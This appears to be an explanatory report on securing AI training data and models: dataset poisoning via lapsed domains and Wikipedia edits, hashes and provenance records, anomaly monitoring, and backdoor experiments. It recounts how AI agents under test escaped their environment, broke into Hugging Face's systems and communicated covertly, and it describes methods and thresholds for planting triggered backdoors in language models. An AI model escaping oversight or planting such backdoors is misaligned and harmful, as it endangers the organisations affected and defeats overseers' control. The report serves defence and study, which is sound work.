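An attacker could have bought 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. Carlini and colleagues simulated an attack on their own copy of the dataset. They replaced 1,000 images, and the model trained on that copy misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of attempts.

Older lists tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new lists can be vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

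To see whether anyone still downloaded such old lists, the researchers bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests, returning an error in place of every image. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. These figures date from 2022 and 2023, and the prices and percentages will have changed since. Domains still lapse, though, so a team using an address list today has reason to repeat the lookups.

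Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that somebody had already done this, by searching for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed. In CC-3M, they compared pictures by similarity and found one such domain, which belonged to a speculator serving advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but that result is weaker because nobody had saved the original image files. They had to compare numerical summaries of what each picture showed, and these could miss a small and careful alteration. By this measure about 183 million images had changed by August 2022, and the researchers inspected only a sample of the domains.

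### What hashes at curation fix, and what they break

Carlini and colleagues consider image hashes recorded at curation perfect protection against someone swapping the images later. They are right about that one attack, provided the downloader discards every image that no longer matches its hash.

Enforcing the hashes can discard much of a dataset because websites constantly resize, crop or reformat their pictures for innocent reasons, and any of these changes alters the hash. The researchers compared CC-3M's original images, saved in 2018, with a fresh download in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched. A user who enforced the hashes would have kept a third of the dataset and discarded 1.8 million available pictures, probably almost all of them harmless.

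Perceptual hashes change little or not at all when an image is slightly altered, so checking images against them would keep more of the data than checking against cryptographic hashes. The COYO-700M dataset includes perceptual hashes. But they offer little protection against an attacker who knows about the check, who can craft a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original.

Hashes also give no protection if the download program doesn't check them. PubFig and FaceScrub both included hashes before this research, but of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one verified them. Some of the LAION lists came with hashes of the web address and caption but not of the image, which is the only part that the new owner of a lapsed domain can change.

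After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six datasets began to publish SHA-256 hashes of their images: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, which made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. Users have to turn the option on. Three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first release, including Falcon RefinedWeb, still had no hashes when the researchers revised the paper.

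If nobody kept the original files, the new LAION-400M hashes probably come from a later download. Users could then detect changes made after that download, but not changes made between the time the curator listed the images and the download.

### Snapshots of pages that anyone can edit

Hashes recorded at curation cannot stop frontrunning on Wikipedia, in which an attacker edits an article just before a snapshot copies it. Several programs copy the English articles in order of their identification numbers, at a steady speed, and Wikipedia publishes their progress live. Carlini and colleagues used one snapshot to predict when the next would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. Roughly a third of the reversions they studied took more than an hour, which is long enough for a snapshot to copy a malicious edit before it is reverted.

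The 6.5% figure that NSA cites for English Wikipedia combines those two measurements. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, and they expect bans and limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker well below these rates.

One proposed defense is to copy Wikipedia's articles in random order over a full day, which would protect an estimated 90% of them from a randomly timed edit. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted moderators' corrections before release, which would catch 90% of bad edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait. The people who run Wikipedia's servers acknowledged the weakness, but the revised paper does not report a change in how they make snapshots.

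Wikipedia publishes the time of every edit, so if a company has recorded which revision of each article it trained on, it can check a month later which of its copies contain an edit that volunteers have since reverted.

### The advice of May 2025

The joint guidance that NSA and its partner agencies published in May 2025 draws heavily on this work. It recommends a signed provenance database in the form of an append-only ledger, where staff can add entries but cannot alter or remove old ones. A common way to build one is to put the hash of each entry into the next, so that changing an old entry breaks every link after it. According to NSA, this helps ensure that no single party can manipulate the data without detection. However, an administrator with sole control of the database could rebuild the whole chain, so somebody else has to keep a copy of the latest hash.

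Banerjee and Aarne propose adding storage hardware that cannot overwrite data, a second person's approval for every change to a dataset, copies in distant locations and regular rehashing. They concede that such measures slow work enough to deter companies from adopting them.

Under NSA's rules for revisions, whoever makes a change signs it, and the original keeps its own signature. If an engineer permanently crops or flips an image, the result becomes a new entry with a note of what changed. Before each training run, the company verifies the database's certificate. If the check fails, it stops the run and audits the entire database. NSA accepts that companies sometimes need to delete old material, which is hard to reconcile with an append-only design. The simplest compromise is to delete the data and keep its entry and hash.

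Buyers should check purchased data as far as possible and sign it on arrival. The NSA also suggests that they require a formal certificate from the supplier stating that the data contains no known compromised material. It recommends that curators of address lists periodically download the listed data again and remove or flag whatever has changed.

Scraped data is harder because it has no curator or approved original. Here NSA borrows Carlini and colleagues' idea of accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. A company that tries this has to count the copies before its duplicate filter deletes them. The rule would also discard everything that exists in only one place, which would be a heavy loss for a coding assistant. It might not stop the attacker in the example, who had already published the same file under three accounts.

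NSA advises organisations that cannot vet web-crawled data not to use it until a better system of trust exists. Large developers have the staff to vet it, but NSA says nobody can yet prescribe precise methods for filtering data at that scale and describes the work as best-effort.

### What 2026 added

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and seven foreign agencies produced the eight-country guidance of March 2026 by revising and expanding an earlier Australian publication. MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026) lists quarantine and testing for data among the main additions. An organisation keeps outside data on isolated machines, scans it automatically for problems such as malicious content and poisoning, and moves it to internal systems only after it passes. The protection depends on whether the scan can recognise poison.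 At the least, quarantine gives the organisation a definite point at which to hash the data and start the record.

According to the same guidance, methods that show every change to a dataset since its creation are still in development. NCSC-NZ and the other agencies therefore recommend using hashes, signatures and reputable suppliers for now.

### SLSA, C2PA and bills of materials

Companies can choose among several formats for recording where training data came from. The names are easy to confuse, so it helps to start with what an investigator wants to know.

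A build attestation is a signed statement meant to show how a file came to exist. The system that made the file produces the statement, which records what went in and what process ran. The best-known scheme is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which Google based on its internal controls, released in 2021, and then handed to the Open Source Security Foundation. Its levels become stricter, so a team can start with a simple record and add isolation later. For a model, the attestation identifies the automated account that trained it, and an insider who overwrites the weights afterwards cannot produce a matching statement.

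Chaudhuri and colleagues reported in 2024 that Google was still adopting SLSA for its models. The higher levels were difficult to reach because training runs are long and hard to isolate. Google's records of training data did not yet show whether anyone had altered the data, and its engineers had not decided how detailed the records should be. A record could give only a dataset's address, or it could encode every item so that someone could later test whether a particular example had been in the training set.

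C2PA's signed records, called Content Credentials, list what a file was made from (its "ingredients"), with a hash for each. A photo can contain its own credential, but a dataset or model usually needs a separate file for it. Under C2PA's guidance, a fine-tuned model has two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning data. Each checkpoint's credential can list the previous checkpoint and the data used since, forming a chain that investigators can follow backwards.

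A photo may also carry a credential made before the crawler found it, which documents history the company could not have recorded itself. The signature does not make the picture truthful, as NSA's guidance also notes. One of C2PA's examples gives SHA-1 as the hash function for a model file, so anyone who copies the examples should read them closely.

A bill of materials lists the ingredients of a whole product. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, a company with good lists can find every affected product by searching for the dataset's name. Chaudhuri and colleagues explain that a bill of materials covers what is in a product, while SLSA's signed provenance also covers how it was made.

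Governments have focused on this format in 2026. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) agreed a minimum list of contents for AI systems, divided into seven groups. The entry for each model includes a hash and a description of its lineage, such as the model it was fine-tuned or distilled from. The lineage description would have led investigators to the third model in the example. The dataset group covers provenance, content, statistical properties and sensitivity, according to Digital Watch's *G7 working group advances cybersecurity approach for AI systems*.

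The G7 list also includes a digital signature by whoever wrote the bill of materials, and it names that author separately from the model's producer. The signature matters because, according to C2PA's guidance, files in SPDX 2.3, a common format for bills of materials, carried no signature, so an attacker could edit the hashes in them.

The G7 list is voluntary and adds to the general requirements for software rather than replacing them. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the French cyber agency ANSSI, says the list will probably change as the technology does. The US cyber agency CISA and its partners updated the general requirements on 29 July in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), so a company following both has two recent documents to reconcile.

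A company could use all of these formats together. Most of the work is making the identifiers match, because nobody could tell that "web code, spring" in a bill of materials refers to dataset version 12.

### Accurate records of bad data

Every field in the doctored file's record was correct, including the engineer's approval. Accurate records make poisoned data easier to remove, but on their own they seldom make it easier to notice unless the source is suspicious. A company that records each account's age, or when a domain last changed hands, can hold material from new accounts or domain owners for review, though a patient attacker would respond by using old accounts.

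Much of the history of older collections is gone. A company may have a folder of text from 2019 with no download times and no note of the filters, and many of the original pages will have changed or vanished. It can hash the folder today and record the missing details as unknown, as the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group recommends when a producer has given no version number. Recording them as unknown is better than making a plausible guess, which an investigator would later have to disprove. Data that keeps changing, such as a live log of users' requests, has no finished version to describe, so a team has to freeze a copy before it can record anything definite about what the model saw.

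### The cost of keeping everything

Storing a 32-byte hash for each of the five billion images in LAION-5B would take 160 GB, less than 0.1% of the space the images take up.

Records take up proportionally more space for text because the documents are small. Suppose a company has a billion documents averaging four kilobytes and writes ten 200-byte entries for each. The text takes up four terabytes and the records two. The company can shrink the records considerably by storing each filter's version and settings once per dataset, and keeping only the address, time, hashes and filter results for each document.

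Keeping the data itself costs more than keeping records about it. A hash can show that a page has changed but can't restore the old version, so an investigator who wants to see what the model was trained on needs the original bytes. If the company follows NSA's rule and also saves a resized, a cropped and a flipped copy of every image, it stores roughly four times as many images. It can avoid storing these copies by making the changes during training and recording the code and random seed, provided the code still gives the same result later.

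### Synthetic data and contractors

The source of synthetic data, which one model generates to train another, is the generating model and its prompt rather than a web page. Banerjee and Aarne consider it critical to record which model produced each sample because of an effect called subliminal learning. A model with a hidden trait can pass it on through unrelated text if the model trained on that text shares the same base model. A reviewer could read every sample and find nothing wrong, so the record of which model generated them would be one of the few clues left.

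The record for synthetic data leads to the model that generated it, which had its own training data, some of it perhaps also synthetic. Tracing one suspicious answer can therefore lead back through several generations of models, and the investigation stops at the first one whose developer kept no records or will not share them.

Developers buy worked examples and ratings from outside contractors, and usually see only the delivered files. A contractor can supply a complete, signed history naming the worker, the time and the instructions for every item, but the buyer cannot independently check whether it is true. Banerjee and Aarne say that more research is needed before suppliers can credibly prove the integrity of their data. The certificate that the NSA recommends covers only *known* compromised data, so an honest supplier could sign it for a batch without knowing the batch was poisoned.

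A buyer can have two contractors label the same sample of data, then compare their labels. This might expose careless or crude mislabelling by one of them, but it would not reveal a few trigger examples in the data that only one firm handled.

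## Monitoring access, data and model behaviour

Hashes, signatures and provenance records help most once somebody suspects a problem. Anomaly monitoring should raise that suspicion, ideally before a poisoned dataset or altered checkpoint reaches users. A security team can watch the logs of who accessed and changed files, the statistics of incoming data, and the model's answers to a fixed set of test prompts. For each, the team needs a baseline, a test for departures from it, and a plan for responding to them.

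### Who wrote to the checkpoint

An access log lists who opened a file, when, and from which machine. A change log lists writes, deletions and new settings. Suppose the coding-assistant company's training job saves a checkpoint every two hours, using the same automated account and the same cluster each time. The baseline is then twelve writes a day, so a thirteenth would stand out. A write from an engineer's personal account would also stand out, even if the file looked normal.

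Comparing each write with a list of authorised work is safer than comparing it with past habits. Every new checkpoint should match a scheduled job, and every edit to a dataset should match an approved request. An engineer's approved repair to a broken run at 3 a.m. would then raise no alert, even though it falls outside usual working hours. Tampering by an insider would raise one, even if it had happened every Thursday for a year and so looked routine.

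If nobody can match a write to authorised work, the team stops any job that is about to load the file and saves a copy of the file and the logs. One person asks the account's owner about the write, and another checks the file against its signed manifest. If the owner can't explain the write, the team revokes the credential and restores the last approved version of the file.

Reviewing access logs is much easier when few accounts have write access. Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* describes roles that let an organisation give most of its members read-only access. If only three accounts can change a model, a reviewer can read every entry in the log.

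Stolen credentials are harder to spot, because the log shows a legitimate account doing something it has permission to do. The location they are used from can still reveal the theft. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026), an analysis of the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, points out that the intruders used valid credentials from networks where those credentials had never appeared before. Delinea sells identity-security products and so has an interest in this conclusion, but Hugging Face reached it too and committed to tools that flag such use.

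Alerts can also stop working unnoticed, for example when a log's format changes. GitLab (2026) checks for this every week by staging suspicious acts, such as resetting an administrator's password, on a test copy of its systems. The tests run at random times, and each must produce an alert that reaches the team's dashboards. A model developer could do the same by having an unauthorised account overwrite a dummy checkpoint.

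### Statistics of incoming data

Data engineers can't read billions of documents, but they can measure the share from each source, the share that are duplicates, and how often each labeller uses each label. If one labeller marks 12% of insecure code samples as safe and the others mark about 3%, somebody should review that labeller's work. The baseline for comparison comes from earlier batches, which may also contain poisoned data, so these tests can only detect change.

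The chi-squared test is a simple way to compare a new batch with the baseline. The engineer sorts the items into categories and works out how many to expect in each. For each category, the engineer squares the difference between the observed and expected counts and divides by the expected count. The sum is the score:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

In this invented example, the company samples 10,000 newly crawled code files and sorts them by the age of the account that published them.

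| Age of account | Expected | Observed | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over a year | 7,000 | 6,900 | 1.4 |
| One month to a year | 2,500 | 2,480 | 0.2 |
| Under a month | 500 | 620 | 28.8 |

The score is 30.4. If nothing had changed and each file arrived independently of the others, a score above 13.8 would occur in about one week in a thousand, and a score of 30.4 or higher in about one week in four million.

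Files don't arrive independently, though. One new user may upload 100 at once, which makes high scores much more common than the formula predicts. The company can deal with this by calculating the score for each of the past 50 weeks and investigating any new week that scores well above them. It also needs to set a minimum size of change to investigate, because with ten million files, a rise in the share from new accounts from 5% to 5.1% would score about 210, although it might mean very little.

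The test is poor at finding small amounts of poison. If the 240 doctored files from the earlier example arrived among ten million others, they would raise the share from new accounts by only about 0.002 percentage points. The company could test narrower groups, such as files that mention a particular firm. But if it tests 10,000 groups a week and accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm in each, it will get about ten false alarms.

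When a batch fails, the company keeps it out of training while engineers read a sample of the files behind the change in the numbers. They also need to find out why the change happened.

### Telling drift from tampering

More files from new accounts could mean an attack, or just a popular new programming course. The change log helps to separate the two.

1. Engineers recalculate the statistic for each hour or each crawler batch to find out when the shift began.
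2. They list every change to the crawler, the filters and the data shortly before that time. A change made afterwards can't be the cause.
3. They repeat the test without the files that each change affected. If the score returns to normal, they have probably found the cause.
4. They check whether the person who made the change had permission, and ask that person to confirm making it.

Suppose the shift began at 2 p.m. on Tuesday, and the log shows that an engineer added a new code-hosting site to the crawler at 1.40 p.m., with approval. When that site's files are excluded, the share of files from new accounts falls back to 5%. Nobody has tampered with the company's systems. The files might still be poisoned, because the approval covered the crawler's settings and nobody had yet checked what the site hosts.

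If the log instead shows that a contractor's account emptied the filter's list of blocked publishers at 1.40 p.m., and there is no request for that change, the company should suspect tampering. It should then restore the list, filter the batch again and investigate the account.

The log may also contain no matching entry. Someone may have made a change without logging it, but the cause more likely lies outside the company. Neither students joining a course nor an attacker publishing doctored files would appear in the change log, because neither touches the company's systems. NSA's rule of thumb about abrupt changes doesn't help much either, since both can start overnight, so the engineers have to read the files to tell them apart. Joining statistics to the change log therefore works well for finding tampering inside the company but poorly for finding poison from the public web.

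### The model's answers to fixed prompts

Before releasing a model, the company can give it 500 coding tasks and record how many answers pass a security check, say 480 (96%). It can then send the same tasks to the live service every day, with the same settings, and compare the results.

The score will vary by chance from run to run. If the answers vary independently, two runs of the same model on 500 tasks will usually score within about two and a half percentage points of each other. The team can estimate this variation better by running the approved copy 20 times before release. A score of 95% would then be unremarkable, but 90% would justify an investigation.

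The team first repeats the test, then checks the change log for edits to the system prompt, the settings and the server software. It also compares the hashes of the deployed files with the manifest. If the hashes match, the weights on disk have not changed since approval, and a score that is still low may be due to an ordinary fault in the service, as with Anthropic's quality problems in 2025. Returning to the previous version protects users in the meantime.

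An insider who knows the test prompts can make sure an altered model answers them well. The company can keep some prompts secret and replace a few each month, first running the new ones on the approved copy to get a baseline. This doesn't help with a backdoor whose trigger the testers don't know. Detecting one calls for the scanners that researchers are developing to examine finished models.

After the Hugging Face intrusion, Rohit Valia, the head of the AI company Tumeryk, recommended testing open models for changes in behaviour. Such tests reveal only alterations that affect the tested answers, so a "trust score" can't verify that nobody has altered a model, contrary to his claim quoted in SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*.

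### A thousand alerts for five attacks

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a company logs one million events a day, of which five are hostile. A detector that catches 99% of hostile events and has a false-positive rate of 0.1% would, on average, raise about 1,000 false alarms a day and about five real ones.

On an average day, the detector catches 4.95 of the five hostile events. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,995 harmless events, or 0.1%. The security team therefore gets about 1,005 alerts, and only about one in 200 is real. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take 21 people a full working day.

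A detector that caught every attack would barely improve this, because the false alarms would remain. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.01% would help much more, leaving about 100 false alarms and five real ones.

These numbers are invented, but the workload is realistic. A thousand alerts a day is about 365,000 a year, and The Hacker News' *One Missed Threat Per Week* (2026) gives an average of about 450,000 per organisation, from a study of 25 million alerts. Teams sort alerts by severity and often ignore the lowest. In the same study, nearly 1% of confirmed incidents had begun as low-severity or informational alerts. The headline figure of one per week is less reliable, because the article calculates it by giving 1% of 450,000 as 54 instead of 4,500.

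A team can remove most false alarms by waiting until two different signals point to the same event. The table shows how much this helps under different assumptions.

| What triggers an alert | False alarms a day | Hostile events caught | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1,000 | 4.95 | 0.5% |
| Two equally good, independent detectors agree | 1 | 4.90 | 83% |
| The second detector catches only 90% and wrongly flags 1% | 10 | 4.46 | 31% |
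| Both are good, but the second repeats 20% of the first one's false alarms | 200 | 4.90 | 2.4% |

In the second row, both detectors wrongly flag the same harmless event only about one time in a million (0.1% of 0.1%), while the company's chance of missing a hostile event rises only from 1% to 2%. Even a mediocre second detector removes 99% of the false alarms.

Combining detectors helps much less if they make the same mistakes. A detector that flags unusual login hours and one that flags unusual locations will both go off when an engineer travels abroad. Access logs and tests of the model's answers are less likely to raise false alarms for the same reason, so an unusual login followed by a drop in the model's test score is stronger evidence of tampering than a login that is unusual in two ways. To connect the two events, the team needs records that share a detail, such as an account or file,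 and clocks that agree.

Some attacks appear in only one monitoring stream. Poisoned data on a public website leaves no trace in the company's access log, and a backdoored checkpoint may pass every test prompt. A company that always waits for two signals will miss these attacks. A sensible precaution is to keep a short list of events that each trigger an immediate alert, such as any write to an approved checkpoint.

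### What surfaced the intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' ability to attack software, with some safeguards switched off. AI agents running on those models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI's technical report describes this as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. Hugging Face believes the agents were looking for the test's answers.

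Hugging Face discovered the break-in by combining several warnings, according to its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026. The company uses language models to separate real warnings from daily noise in its security data. It later explained that detection was difficult because most of the agents' actions failed, and the few that worked were hidden among thousands that didn't, according to extracts skybrian reposted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

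The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on Saturday 11 July, and the company cut off their access on Monday 13 July. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later corrected its wording on the duration. The whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, including about two and a half inside the company's systems.

Some of that delay came after detection. Delinea quotes Hugging Face's admission that it "failed to correctly raise the alert's criticality and trigger the on-call team". The disclosure doesn't give the time of the first alert, so two and a half days is only an upper limit on how long the warning went unanswered. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* attributes the delay to a failure to correlate the signals, but Hugging Face's statement contradicts that. Better correlation would not have alerted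 the on-call team that weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI took longer to understand what had happened. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July for help revoking credentials it had found during its own investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and OpenAI only then realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI's report also lists earlier signs of trouble. In May, its agents used an internal package server in unexpected ways to communicate with each other, and in early July they caused an outage on it.

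### Rebuilding the action log

On 27 July, Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Its summary, which Schneier reprinted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reports about 17,600 recovered actions in about 6,280 groups.

Much of this record came from the agents' own logs. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of these from an outside server the agents had used as a base. Investigators worked out which commands the entries represented and matched them with the company's own logs. The agents had encrypted much of their material, and commercial AI services refused to analyse it because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. The company estimates that the analysis took hours instead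 of the usual days.

The first automated scan of the captured traffic missed about three quarters of the credentials that investigators eventually found in it. They recovered the rest after reproducing the agents' encoding. If they had stopped after the first scan, they would have badly underestimated the damage.

An intruder's log can be incomplete or wrong. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists "hallucinated log artifacts" among the signs of an AI-driven attack, and Hugging Face had to separate real effects from decoy activity. Checking the entries against the company's own logs reduces this problem, but only for actions that reached its systems. The figure of 17,600 covers only what investigators recovered, and nobody has published the true total.

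Outside evidence supports part of the record. The security company HiddenLayer found two public repositories on Hugging Face where the agents had stored tools, command output and stolen files. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a version of HiddenLayer's report, describes 510 retrieved items, uploaded over about eight and a half hours. Those hours make up roughly 8% of the campaign and include the period when the agents were gaining wider access.

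### Write access, changes and publication

An intruder may be able to change a file but leave it untouched, or may change an internal copy that never reaches users. Dubach therefore recommends reporting access, modification and publication separately. The table does this, using findings from Dubach, Delinea, noze and Hugging Face's disclosure.

| Question | Finding | Published basis |
|---|---|---|
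| Could the agents write to internal source code? | Yes, in a small set of repositories | Permissions of the credentials they obtained |
| Did they change source code that Hugging Face went on to use? | No such change found | Review of commits, branches and automated workflows |
| Did they change the internal database they entered? | No write found | Audit log for the whole intrusion |
| Did altered software reach users? | No | Published packages and container images matched their expected hashes |
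| Did they alter other people's public models or datasets? | No evidence of it | No specific check described in the disclosure or the timeline's summary |

noze reports that the agents opened a pull request, which proposes a change for someone else to accept, and that the review found no unauthorised commits or branches. Delinea makes the narrower claim that no change shipped, which is consistent with both reports.

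Hugging Face's disclosure also describes the company's software packages and container images as "verified clean", but reports only "no evidence of tampering" for public models, datasets and Spaces (apps hosted on the site). The timeline's summary is firmer: it states that the incident affected no customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages, apart from five datasets that the agents read, which seemed to be connected with the test. Neither text mentions comparing the public files with hashes from before the intrusion.

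There are other reasons to think the public files are unchanged. Delinea reports that the agents tried and failed twice to reach the hub's main production database, and that access rules blocked every attempt to alter cloud resources. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agents made all their destructive cloud requests in a mode that only simulates the result. This suggests the agents were cautious, but it is weaker evidence than the blocked requests because it describes their behaviour in only one kind of system.

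Tampering with public models therefore looks unlikely. But the published evidence consists of blocked routes and logs that showed no changes, so the conclusion depends on those logs being reliable. For the software packages, Hugging Face compared the files themselves. It could make an equally strong case for the models by comparing them with hashes stored outside the affected systems before 11 July. Users who kept a manifest from before that date can already do this for the models it covers, while others have to rely on Hugging Face's review.

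Outside specialists helped Hugging Face investigate, but the company published the conclusions itself, and noze's timeline lists independent forensic confirmation as still missing. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, later spent six days at OpenAI. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), they studied how roughly 700 agents had communicated and coordinated, which is a separate question from whether any file on Hugging Face changed.

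Even a complete comparison of hashes would miss a backdoor that was already in a model when its publisher uploaded it.

### Generalising from one intrusion

The Hugging Face case is good evidence that correlating weak signals can expose an attack on a working model hub, and that the warning can then fail to reach the people who need it. It can't show how often such monitoring succeeds, because nobody knows how many other intrusions the same system has missed, and Hugging Face's disclosure gives no false-positive rate. Dubach similarly argues that one unusual test with reduced safeguards is weak evidence of how often agents will carry out such attacks.

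The agents also behaved very differently from someone trying to tamper with a model unnoticed. They took thousands of actions over a few days, and they seem to have been trying to read files rather than change them. An insider who swaps one checkpoint during working hours, using their usual machine and a valid account, might leave a single entry in the log. Hugging Face's experience gives little indication of whether anyone would notice that entry.

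## Experiments with poisoned training data

Researchers who poison training data themselves know exactly where the poisoned data is, unlike investigators of a real intrusion, so they can measure how much of it is needed to change a model and how often a check finds it.

### 250 documents at every model size

Before 2025, experimenters usually assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Large models looked fairly safe because that percentage of their training data is an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough instead in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

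The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens of text per weight. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The planted behaviour was harmless. After a trigger phrase, the model was supposed to produce gibberish, and otherwise it was supposed to write normally. Each poisoned document opened like an ordinary one, then contained the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text hard to predict:

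perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th of N tokens. A perplexity of 50 means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and counted a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack.

With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed at every size when only 100 were used. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the 250 made up a smaller share of the training data for larger models.

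| Weights in the model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Souly and colleagues found similar results in smaller follow-up experiments. They took a half-trained open model, Pythia, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Poisoned samples made up between 0.1% and 5% of the data, but success depended mainly on how many of them the model was trained on. They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to do the same. Making the trigger work more than 80% of the time took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

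### What 250 documents have not been shown to do

It is easy to teach a model to produce gibberish. In its account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that affect code or bypass safety rules. The 240 doctored files in the coding-assistant example are close to the number that worked here, but the study gives no direct evidence that 240 files could teach a model to insert security flaws.

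The main experiments also stopped at pre-training. A company would go on to post-train the model, which might weaken the backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested this on a small scale with the models that switched to German, training them further on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the trigger's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and longer training cut it almost to zero in Pythia.

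That result is encouraging, but the researchers knew what they had planted and wrote examples to counter it. A company that doesn't know what the attacker wanted can't write such examples. Souly and colleagues describe earlier research on whether backdoors survive post-training as inconclusive. In one study, backdoors that make a model output gibberish mostly survived, while backdoors that bypass safety rules mostly didn't. Another study found that larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors, though these were not planted during pre-training.

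### Benchmarks that missed the poison

Souly and colleagues ran one of their poisoned Pythia models through eight standard benchmarks whose questions did not contain the trigger. Its scores were all within one percentage point of the clean model's.

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues got a similar result with false facts instead of a hidden trigger. They planted false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary by the US government health agency AHRQ. NYU Langone, the medical centre whose researchers led the work, identifies the dataset as the Pile, a large public collection of text.

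They altered as little as 0.001% of the data. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a later review, reports that harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them then rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. That share of the data is about six times the share that 250 documents made up in Souly and colleagues' largest run, but the two attacks are too different to compare usefully.

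Alber and colleagues got better results by comparing the model's answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, which stores accepted medical facts as links, for example between a drug and the diseases it treats. Their check flagged claims that the graph didn't support. It caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, with an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines the share of harmful passages caught with the share of flagged passages that were harmful, so these figures imply that about one in five flagged passages was a false alarm. In a service where harmful answers are rarer than in the test, false alarms would make up a larger share of flagged passages.

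This check protects the user but doesn't repair the model, which retains what it learned from the poisoned data. It also requires a trusted source of facts. Medicine has several, but the developer of a coding assistant has no comparable source for checking whether a new function is safe, and would have to run a security scanner on the code.

*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes from the study that benchmark scores can't be the main evidence that a model is safe. It adds that for systems that search documents or act on a user's behalf, hostile instructions hidden in a web page or clinical note are often a more pressing danger than poisoned training data. A hospital with a limited budget might reasonably deal with these instructions first.

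### Ten examples and about an hour

An attacker who controls the fine-tuning needs far fewer examples. In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a university lecturer who also works for the code-security company Semgrep, fine-tuned an open-weight model to write code that lets attackers run their own commands on the machine that uses it. Digital Trends, citing a report in The Register, says ten poisoned examples were enough to make the model do this reliably. The work took roughly an hour and cost less than $100.

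This was one small demonstration, and the Digital Trends report gives neither the number of trials nor an error rate. Semgrep also sells tools for finding insecure code, so it benefits from the publicity. The low number is still plausible. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, the number of examples needed varied from 20 to 90 depending on a single training setting, so the evidence doesn't support treating either 10 or 250 as a fixed threshold.

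Paxton-Fear found that larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones. Banerjee and Aarne cite a separate study of 24 models in which the larger ones learned malicious behaviour faster from small amounts of poisoned data.

Paxton-Fear's demonstration did not test the filters that developers use on their own training data, because she chose the data herself. She was in the position of a dishonest publisher who downloads a good model, alters it and uploads the result. A company that downloads such a model never sees the ten training examples. Its defences are a signature from the original developer and the scanners that researchers are building for finished models.

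### The odds of finding one by reading

A company that does hold the training data could have people read a random sample of it. If a corpus of N documents contains k poisoned ones, and reviewers read n documents chosen at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one poisoned document is roughly:

1 − (1 − n/N)ᵏ

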